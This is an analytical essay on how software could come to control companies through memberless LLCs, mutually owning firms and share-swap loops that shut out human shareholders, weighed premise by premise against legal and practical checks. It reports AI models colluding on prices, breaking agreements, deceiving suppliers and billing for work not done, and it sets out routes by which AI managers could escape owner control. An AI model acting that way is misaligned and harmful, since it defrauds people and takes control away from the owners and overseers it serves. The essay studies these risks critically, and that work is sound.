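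The software still depends on the members, who can usually rewrite the agreement. In the simplest version of Bayern's technique, the founder sets up an LLC as its only member, adopts the agreement, transfers the computers and the rights to the software to the company, and then withdraws so that no member remains to rewrite the agreement. The result resembles Dan-Cohen's Personless Corporation. Under the uniform act behind the LLC laws of more than twenty states, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members, but Bayern reads this as a default that the agreement can change. New York allows 180 days or whatever other period the agreement sets.

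### Two companies that are each other's only members

A second version avoids the question of whether an LLC can exist without members. The founder sets up two LLCs whose operating agreements leave decisions to software. Each company becomes a member of the other, and the founder then withdraws from both. Each is now the other's only member, so the ownership loop is fully closed.

Bayern points out that Delaware's section 160(c), which cancels the votes of shares held in such a loop, applies to corporations. The typical LLC statute has no such rule, because its drafters were not concerned with directors fighting off takeovers of public companies. Votes also matter less here than they did for Alder and Birch. The operating agreements have already put the software in charge, so neither LLC ever needs to vote as a member of the other, and the software would stay in control even if a state extended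 the Delaware rule to LLCs.

The founder has to want this outcome, because the technique cannot be used to take a company from members who wish to keep it. A founder who withdraws gives up ownership of the company as well as control.

Human members could also remain but have no power. Bayern imagines an LLC that pays 1,000 strangers a small sum each to become members. Any change requires 990 of them to agree, and 20 have taken another small payment to vote no on everything. Even if all the others wanted to overrule the software, they would have only 980 votes.

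### Scherer's objection

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, the lawyer Matthew Scherer (2018) argued that courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member had left. He relied partly on definitions. New York's statute describes an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so in his view a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. Bayern thinks this argument reflects a broader objection, that courts would find a company without people absurd.

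In his 2019 reply, Bayern argued that a definition cannot override the sections that govern when a company dissolves. Virginia lets a founder create an LLC with no members and sets no default deadline for finding one. Dissolution only begins the process of closing a company, and the company still exists during that process, which can take years.

He also asked how a case would reach a court. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the company. It is unclear what legal wrong they have suffered. If a judge cancelled the sale, the former owner might get the house back and keep the money.

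Bayern has the stronger argument about definitions, and the definitions don't affect the two-company version anyway, because each LLC has a member that is a legal person. But the buyer in his example is harmless. A court would have much more reason to intervene if the two companies had defrauded their customers, and in *Speiser v. Baker* a Delaware judge considered the purpose of the voting rule as well as its wording. That judge could leave the decision to the public shareholders. If two LLCs were owned only by each other, there would be nobody to take control, so a court would probably have to close them or appoint someone to run them. Bayern accepts that the state can sue, regulate or dissolve such companies like any others.

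A founder may need only one state that permits the arrangement, because American courts generally decide disputes about a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it was formed. No court appears to have ruled on the arrangement.

### Companies that are hard to deter

LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, doubted that an LLC could last without members but accepted that two LLCs could be each other's only members. LoPucki thought ordinary Delaware corporations could do much the same. Delaware's directors must be natural persons, but the statute lets a corporation's certificate replace the board with another arrangement. To test this, LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate said that it would have no board and that BA 230 LLC would manage it. Delaware granted the charter, but this is weaker evidence than a court ruling because nobody had challenged the arrangement.

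Two corporations could then manage each other, with one owning all the shares of the other and issuing none of its own. Because there would be no directors to elect, the loss of voting rights under section 160(c) would matter little.

Bayern thought such companies added little risk, because software can already do business through one willing human partner. LoPucki replied that a government can threaten that partner with prison, and the partner's friends and relatives can object. A company run only by software can lose only its money, so LoPucki expected these companies to be most successful in crime.

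Companies controlled by software would also be easy to copy. A founder can form a company in as little as an hour, or for as little as $70. LoPucki imagined ten jurisdictions that each have a 90 percent chance of banning such companies. If a company had a copy in all ten, on average one copy would survive. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one copy survived would be about 65 percent. Governments often follow one another, so the chance could be lower.

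LoPucki wrote that nobody could deter a software-controlled company from its goals, only from particular ways of pursuing them. That is a smaller problem than it sounds, because most laws restrict how goals are pursued. Software told to make money would have a reason to pay its taxes if evading them cost more. However, a fine only works on a company that has something to lose. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), the economist Claudio Zucca argues that owners could split a business among many AI entities with hardly any capital, because each costs almost nothing to create. Many of them might also run on the same model, so one defect could cause harm through all of them at once.

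### Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom

European law generally requires a person to fill some role in a company. Bayern and colleagues describe the rules of three countries as they stood in 2017. In Germany, the director must be a person, even if a company can exist without members.

Swiss companies need at least one human director or managing officer. That person can leave daily decisions to software but might be liable for them, because Swiss courts might not treat software as a lawful delegate. The shareholders could promise to cover that person's losses, and software could then run the company in fact though not in law. If the companies owned one another with no outside shareholders, which Swiss law forbids, that promise would come only from other companies controlled by the same software.

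A Swiss foundation has no members from the start, so it seems better suited to software, but the government expects at least three human trustees. The foundation's purpose must also benefit somebody, so a foundation run only for the software's benefit might not qualify.

Britain requires every company to have at least one human director but has no such rule for limited liability partnerships (LLPs). An LLP needs two members, which can both be companies, and its private agreement could provide that a program's decisions count as the LLP's. If both members were American LLCs of the kind Bayern describes, the whole chain might contain no humans.

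An LLP whose members had all left would be much less stable. A creditor could ask a court to close it, and the registrar could eventually strike it off because it would have no members to sign its accounts.

### Knobel: the founder who disappears from the paperwork

Governments try to identify a company's beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it. Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, a group that campaigns for financial transparency, asked in May 2025 who the beneficial owner would be if AI ran the company. He thought the problem was not entirely new, because circular ownership already produces companies with no person in the ownership chain.

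In one example, John sets up Company A, which sets up and owns Company B. John then transfers his shares in A to B. Each company now owns the other and John holds shares in neither, but he still manages the bank accounts, signs the contracts and makes the main decisions. That control makes him the beneficial owner of both. In Britain the transfer would be void because B is a subsidiary of A, but many American founders could set up this structure with two LLCs.

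On paper, John's companies would look exactly like Bayern's pair. An investigator who found that two companies owned each other could not tell from this whether a person secretly controlled them or no person did. For now, a hidden person is much more likely, because people have had reasons to hide their ownership for far longer than software has been able to run a business.

Knobel's first proposal is to count anyone who benefits from an AI-controlled company as a beneficial owner, even if they have no shares or control. Colombia already considers benefits such as the right to dividends. This rule would identify a founder who gave up control but kept the income, but it would identify no one if the companies kept all their profits, as a fully closed loop could do indefinitely.

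Knobel's second proposal, in *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025), is that every company should have at least one human whom the authorities have verified and can hold liable, preferably a local resident who proves their identity in person. He says the authorities should check again whenever the company changes hands, since software could otherwise buy a company that a person had formed. He notes that the rule would also help against conventional circular ownership.

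The second proposal is stronger because it doesn't depend on tracing money. But a company could satisfy it with a figurehead, as Bayern's 1,000 powerless members show. Liability would give the verified person a good reason to watch the software, yet they could do little about what they saw without the power to overrule it or close the company. The recommendations in *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), a paper that opposes legal personhood for AI, include control by natural persons, which comes closer to what a human principal has.

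### State laws against AI personhood

Several American states have tried to settle the matter by declaring that AI is not a legal person. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* lists four that have enacted such laws: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Tennessee's bill, which passed its House 93 to 2, excludes AI from the terms "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that at least nine legislatures had introduced or enacted such laws by June 2026. In September a Kentucky lawmaker announced a similar proposal, which would also stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

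A law that only denies AI personhood would probably not affect Bayern's pair of LLCs, because the arrangement does not require the software to be a person or to own anything. LLC A is the legal person that owns LLC B. A bill in the Ohio General Assembly defines a person as a human being or any entity that state law recognises as a person, so an LLC would still count.

The Ohio bill also bars AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers, which is a more serious obstacle. A court would have to decide whether a program holds such a post when the operating agreement merely tells the company to follow the program's decisions. The summary of the Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* extends the ban to any "similar role", which would make it easier for a court to find that the program is covered. Either state might still have trouble applying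 its ban to a company formed elsewhere.

### Delaware's proposed AI company

Delaware is considering the opposite course. A draft bill dated June 2, 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create an Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, with an AI agent as its legally recognised manager. Delaware's secretary of state and the chief executive of Norm Ai, an AI company, presented the plan in July (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*). Stan (2026) noted in *Delaware AIC* that the secretary of state would run the programme and that Norm Ai is building the technology. Quinn (2026) reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that nobody had introduced the bill in the legislature by November 19.

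Under the Delaware bill, each AIC would have a single owner, or member, human or corporate, who must provide enough capital or lose the protection of limited liability, as PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* explains. AICs could operate only in a trial supervised by a committee that includes the state's attorney general and chief justice. Legal scholars have nevertheless asked who would be responsible for an agent's bad behaviour, WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* reports. The bill would also exempt from public disclosure many of the records that AICs submit to regulators.

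The corporate member is the weak point because it could be an LLC owned by another LLC like itself, unless the final law requires a person further up the chain. If two AICs could be each other's members, each might use the same money to meet its duty to fund the other, much as Alder and Birch passed 50 back and forth. The committee could refuse such an application, but only if it checked who owned the member named on the form.

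### Whether such a company already exists

The closest public example of AI management is Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026. Quinn reports that an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and hires the staff. But people set up the shop as an experiment, and an AI manager does not make a company ownerless. LoPucki's BA 230 Corporation had no board, but its founder was a law professor who described it in print.

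Nobody has publicly confirmed a company with neither a human owner nor a human controller. Knobel warned in 2025 that such companies may already exist without anyone checking. Only a few of the more than 140 jurisdictions in his organisation's index had public registers of beneficial owners. A 2021 US law required most companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Under the uniform LLC act, the public filing needs little more than a company's name, its address and an agent to receive legal papers. An operating agreement that put software in charge would stay private.

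## Could AI-run firms shut out their human owners? The argument premise by premise

Bayern's pair of companies needs a founder who is willing to walk away. Taking control of large companies from shareholders who want to keep it would be much harder. The argument that AI-run firms could do this has five premises:

1. AI systems will run large firms and decide how those firms vote their shares.
2. These firms can acquire majorities of one another.
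3. The AI managers will support one another.
4. Legal limits will not stop them.
5. Once the loop is closed, people cannot reopen it.

The argument combines Iwai's closed loop with a broader worry about AI. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies and states have served people fairly well partly because they needed people's work. If AI does that work instead, people could gradually lose influence without any AI system planning a takeover. Kulveit and colleagues add that some AI systems "may even effectively own themselves". A closed loop of AI-run firms is one way this could happen.

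The conclusion depends on every premise. If each had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about 17 percent.

### AI systems will run large firms and vote their shares

Competition is the main reason to expect AI management. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions about investments and suppliers, so companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose business to those that give it up.

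So far AI has publicly run only very small businesses, mostly at a loss. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems in business, gave Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market, $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna made mistakes with staff schedules and placed large unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Andon Labs also put an agent in charge of a café in Stockholm. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the café took in $5,700 in its first month or so and spent over $16,000, some of it on set-up. The agent got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, but it also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and sometimes ordered the bread too late.

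In late 2026 Andon Labs had three leading models start five real businesses each, and all fifteen lost money (Andon Labs, *Make Me a Million-Bench*). Each business had $1,000 and 77 hours (Faisal 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but spent heavily on advertising and lost an average of $203 per business. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but spent very little, so it came first with an average loss of $89. This is a harsh test, since few human founders would make a profit in three days either.

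In a similar experiment, *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing in 72 hours. One billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done.

Simulations allow longer tests. In *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), models ran an invented software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million. Only three models finished with more than that, even in their best runs, and a simple program with fixed rules did better than all of them. In *CEO Arena* (2026), eight models competed as heads of rival companies, and three ranked above a manager that followed fixed rules. The two simulations differ too much for the second result to prove progress.

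A more relevant test may come from the start-up Skyfall AI, which plans to buy a company and give an AI system real authority to double the company's revenue, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). An established company already has customers and staff, so the system would not have to build a business from scratch.

None of this comes close to running a large firm. But the models are improving quickly, and companies can hand over decisions to them one at a time, so AI could plausibly come to manage large firms.

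The claim about votes is weaker. Each of Iwai's twelve companies would vote at only eleven other companies' annual meetings a year. A human board could keep making those decisions with little effort, so competition gives it no reason to hand them over. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of Kulveit and colleagues, makes a similar point about ownership, arguing that people can compete by letting AI systems earn as much money as possible for them without giving those systems any capital. The more likely danger is that directors may delegate the votes because they seem unimportant, as some fund managers have begun to do.

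### The firms can acquire majorities of one another

Buying majorities for cash would cost more than most companies have, but the firms could form a closed loop by swapping shares instead. Suppose twelve AI-run firms are each worth 100 and each have 100 shares, all held by outside shareholders. Each firm issues about 122 new shares and swaps about 11 of them with each of the other eleven for the same number of theirs. Each firm then has about 222 shares outstanding, and the other eleven together hold about 122 of them, or 55 percent.

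Each firm has to issue 100c/(1 − c) new shares for every 100 it already has to place a fraction c of its shares inside the group. Placing 51 percent inside takes 104 new shares, and 90 percent takes 900. The firms can differ in size. Swaps of equal value can put 55 percent of every firm inside the group as long as no firm is worth more than all the others together, though some of the stakes would then exceed 5 percent.

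By the ownership equation, each firm's equity rises from 100 to 222 and its number of shares rises by the same proportion, so a share is still worth 1 on paper. But the outside shareholders' share of the votes falls from 100 percent to 45 percent. The market price would probably drop somewhat, because a bidder could no longer buy control.

Stock-exchange rules are a serious obstacle. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq generally require a shareholder vote before a listed company issues new shares equal to 20 percent or more of its existing ones in exchange for another company's shares. The swap would require issuing six times that amount. The firms could try to stay under the limit by issuing 19 percent at a time, which would bring the group's holding to 50.1 percent after four rounds. But the New York exchange treats a series of related transactions as one, so the rounds would have to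 look like separate deals, probably over several years, and shareholders could replace the directors in the meantime.

The obstacle shrinks as the plan advances. After three rounds the group would hold 41 percent of each firm, and those shares would count in any later vote on a larger share issue. The managers would then need only about one in six of the outsiders' votes.

Directors' duties are another obstacle. Delaware courts are suspicious of directors who issue shares to keep control of a company. In *Condec v. Lunkenheimer* (1967), a Delaware court cancelled shares that a company had issued in a swap with a friendly company, because the main purpose was to stop a bidder from gaining a majority. The people on an AI-run firm's board would risk a similar lawsuit, which gives them a reason to refuse such a swap even if they normally approve whatever the AI systems propose.

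The owners can also say no, since they hold all the votes when the plan begins. Acquiring majorities is therefore one of the weakest points in the argument. The arithmetic works, but the owners would have to agree to the swap or fail to notice its purpose. That is not absurd, given that Japanese managers placed most of their companies' shares with friendly holders over about two decades, and American shareholders now support nearly everything that managers propose. AI systems could present each swap as a business partnership, and some might really be partnerships.

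### Do today's AI companies own one another?

AI companies have already bought stakes in one another, in deals that critics call circular. In one example that investingLive described in October 2025, Nvidia pledges to invest in OpenAI, OpenAI commits to buying cloud services from Oracle, and Oracle buys chips from Nvidia. Critics said such deals could inflate the companies' value.

In that example money goes in a circle but ownership does not, because neither OpenAI nor Oracle receives shares in Nvidia. The same is true of the other large deals that the companies announced or reportedly negotiated in the autumn of 2025:

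| Holder | Company | Stake | Purchase tied to the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | About 27% | $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services |
| Nvidia | OpenAI | Planned investment of up to $100 billion | Nvidia chips for OpenAI's data centres |
| OpenAI | AMD | Right to acquire up to about 10% | AMD chips |
| Nvidia | xAI | Part of a fundraising of about $20 billion | Nvidia chips |
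| Microsoft and Nvidia | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion and $10 billion | $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services |

These are all one-way stakes tied to purchases, and together they do not form an ownership loop. A loop would form if OpenAI exercised its right to AMD shares and AMD then bought shares in OpenAI, or in a company that owns part of OpenAI.

The stakes also do little to protect managers. Microsoft owns 27 percent of OpenAI but can't choose its board, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors. Also, people, not AI systems, run all these companies.

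The AMD deal is still relevant to the share swap because it shows that a large company may hand over a substantial block of votes for something other than money. AMD agreed to give OpenAI up to about 10 percent of its shares for almost no cash, in return for orders. That block was small enough to stay below the exchanges' limit.

### The AI managers will support one another

Human managers of firms in an ownership loop support one another because each can retaliate. That support can end when they quarrel, as in Sweden, or when supporting a partner becomes too expensive, as it did for Japanese companies that held bank shares.

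AI managers might protect one another more reliably if they were all copies of one model. With the same training and nearly the same decision to make, they would probably reach the same answer without communicating. But that answer could favor either the managers or the outside shareholders. If the model tends to side with outside shareholders when a firm does badly, all eleven copies will probably vote that way, making them easier to remove than human managers.

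A mixture of models would make the loop more fragile. Suppose four of the twelve firms use another developer's model and, as a result, vote with the outside shareholders. At each of the other eight firms, the outsiders' 45 percent and those four firms' 20 percent would total 65 percent, enough to replace the board.

The best evidence on cooperation comes from simulations in which Andon Labs has models run competing businesses and lets them email one another. Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 simulations and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, according to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but Andon Labs found this did not fully explain the difference.

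Many of these agreements did not last. In a later simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, the GPT model two and Kimi K3 one. In September 2026, three newer models did not collude, but all of them deceived their suppliers, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

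These results show that some models will collude without being told to, and that some are much more prone to it than others. An agreement about votes would probably be more stable than these results suggest, because a firm that votes against another's managers gains very little and risks losing their support, whereas a vending business that undercuts a cartel gains customers the same day. However, models that collude on prices to earn more for their own business may have no tendency to protect other firms' managers.

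A common reply is that developers will train AI managers to obey the owners, and an obedient manager would not try to escape their control. This reply is strong while people still hold most of the votes, because an obedient manager would not propose the swap if it knew the owners opposed it, and would drop the proposal if they objected.

The reply has a gap, because in a closed loop the other firms hold a majority of each firm's shares. A system trained to obey whoever holds most of the votes would take instructions from the AI systems running the other firms, which would in turn take instructions from it. Developers would have to train the systems to serve the people at the end of the ownership chain, not just the registered shareholders.

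An AI manager assigned to protect a company from raiders might propose swapping shares with friendly firms even if it had no wish to escape human control. The Mitsubishi presidents apparently used such swaps as an ordinary defence in the 1950s. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers risks of this kind unconvincing unless the systems are at least somewhat misaligned, meaning that they pursue something other than what people want. That seems right for the loop as a whole. An obedient system with a narrow task could propose a single swap, but a truthful system would tell the owners how a series of swaps was affecting their votes.

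### Legal limits will not stop them

Most existing limits on voting would not cover the twelve firms' 5 percent stakes. Companies can also seek friendlier laws. Renta (2025), in *Who Will Control AI?*, writes that Delaware made it easier for insiders to escape scrutiny after Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg threatened to move their companies elsewhere. Texas now lets companies bar lawsuits by shareholders who don't hold a large amount of stock. If human founders can win such changes, AI-run firms with large budgets for lawyers and lobbyists might win more.

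Watson gives a more general reason for pessimism. She argues that corporations try to influence the states that created them rather than passively accept regulation. However, she also points out that companies have dominated the world at least twice before, citing the English East India Company and the American monopolies of the late nineteenth century, and that states eventually reined them in.

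Lawmakers would need little new law, since a limit on the group's combined stake would cover the twelve firms. The premise is therefore mostly true of current law but much less convincing as a prediction, especially because a swap by large listed companies would attract attention long before it was complete.

### People cannot reopen the loop

How hard it is to reopen a loop depends mainly on whether any outside shareholders are left. In the example, they still hold 45 percent of each firm, so they can sue. A court could then cancel the shares the firms issued to one another, but only if it found the swap unlawful, which would be difficult if shareholders had approved it after honest disclosure.

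No such plaintiff exists in a fully closed loop. Delaware's attorney general can still ask a court to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers. Regulators can also fine the firms or revoke their licences, but neither installs managers who answer to people.

Creditors would have little power over a loop of profitable firms that didn't need to borrow.

Lawmakers have the strongest legal tools. If a statute cancelled the votes on shares held inside the loop, the 45 percent held by outsiders would carry all the votes, and the outsiders could replace every board at the next meetings. For a fully closed loop, the state would have to find new owners, as the American occupation did for the zaibatsu companies in Japan.

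Lawmakers might no longer want to use these tools. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens, and that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out the conflict and organised resistance that major changes usually provoke.

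The objection is fair. A press scandal helped to break up the loop around Industrivärden, and the news that software had taken control of a dozen large companies would cause a much bigger one. But whether resistance succeeds depends on how much of the economy the loop already runs. A state could easily confront a dozen manufacturers, but would have more trouble with firms that supply its electricity and computing.

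Control of hardware doesn't depend on company law. AI systems run on chips in data centres, which someone can switch off. If the twelve firms rent their computing from a company outside the loop, the people who run that company can stop the AI managers within minutes. The model's developer could also withdraw it or change how it behaves. This check weakens if the loop buys its own data centres and power plants, although these would still be on some state's territory.

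However, switching off the managers does not return the votes to anyone. The firms would still own one another, and a court or a legislature would have to decide who appoints the next managers. Stopping firms that run hospitals or supply food could also do great harm, so people might hesitate to do it even though they could.

The claim that people could never reopen the loop is therefore too strong for any loop that forms in the near future. It becomes more plausible if the outside shareholders are already gone, the loop owns its own computing, and the state depends on the loop.

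### What people would lose

In the mildest outcome, the outside shareholders of the twelve firms would lose their votes but keep their dividends. They would own something like non-voting stock, and might become richer than before if the AI systems managed the firms well.

Beren Millidge predicted something similar for humanity as a whole in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). He argued that during a peaceful transition to an AI economy, people will probably live better but lose control of the economy, even if they own all the capital at the start. He compared them to the landed aristocracy, which owned most of the capital when the Industrial Revolution began and lost its dominance within a century or two.

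Part of Millidge's argument is about dilution. If even 1 percent of all value goes to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share keeps shrinking and falls to half after 69 rounds. He also argues that shareholders have little practical control over managers, who know far more about the business, and that this gap in knowledge will widen when the managers are AI systems.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the economic part of the argument. It argues that people will own the capital by default, so if AI systems earn no wages, all income will go to people as owners. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. The essay that prompted *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* predicted that today's fortunes would all grow at the same rate, which would preserve current inequality.

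The people who overtook the aristocrats could own factories, whereas AI systems cannot legally own anything, so the critics have the better argument about dilution under present law. But the critics assume that owners can make companies pay them. A closed loop of shareholdings would remove that power without giving AI systems any property, because the firms would own the shares and the AI systems would only cast the votes.

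In a worse outcome, people lose the dividends too. The outside shareholders of the twelve firms have a claim on everything the firms own, which is 1,200, so buying them out at full value would leave the firms with nothing. Suppose the boards stop paying dividends and the shares fall to 40 percent of the value of the assets they represent. The firms could then buy out every outsider for 480 and keep 720. Shareholders would have a strong reason not to sell, because the last one to hold out would be entitled on paper to all the remaining assets. Many would probably sell anyway if they expected never to receive a dividend.

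This is much less severe than what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that no longer serves them. Former shareholders could still have wages or state benefits, and the state could tax the firms in the loop.

The remaining possibility is that a few people control the AI systems behind the loop. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that, if developers learn to make AI systems do what people want, a future in which all people lose power is about ten times less likely than either this kind of extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Some technology founders already have a great deal of control over their companies. Renta notes that Zuckerberg has more than 60 percent of the votes at Meta.

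If one developer's model ran all twelve firms, anyone who could secretly change that model would in effect cast 55 percent of the votes in each firm without owning a share. This is the most believable version of the argument, because it doesn't require AI systems to develop aims of their own and because the person would have an obvious motive to build the loop and keep it closed. Such a loop would also be easier to undo than one that no person controlled, since a court can order a person to give up control and can jail one who refuses.
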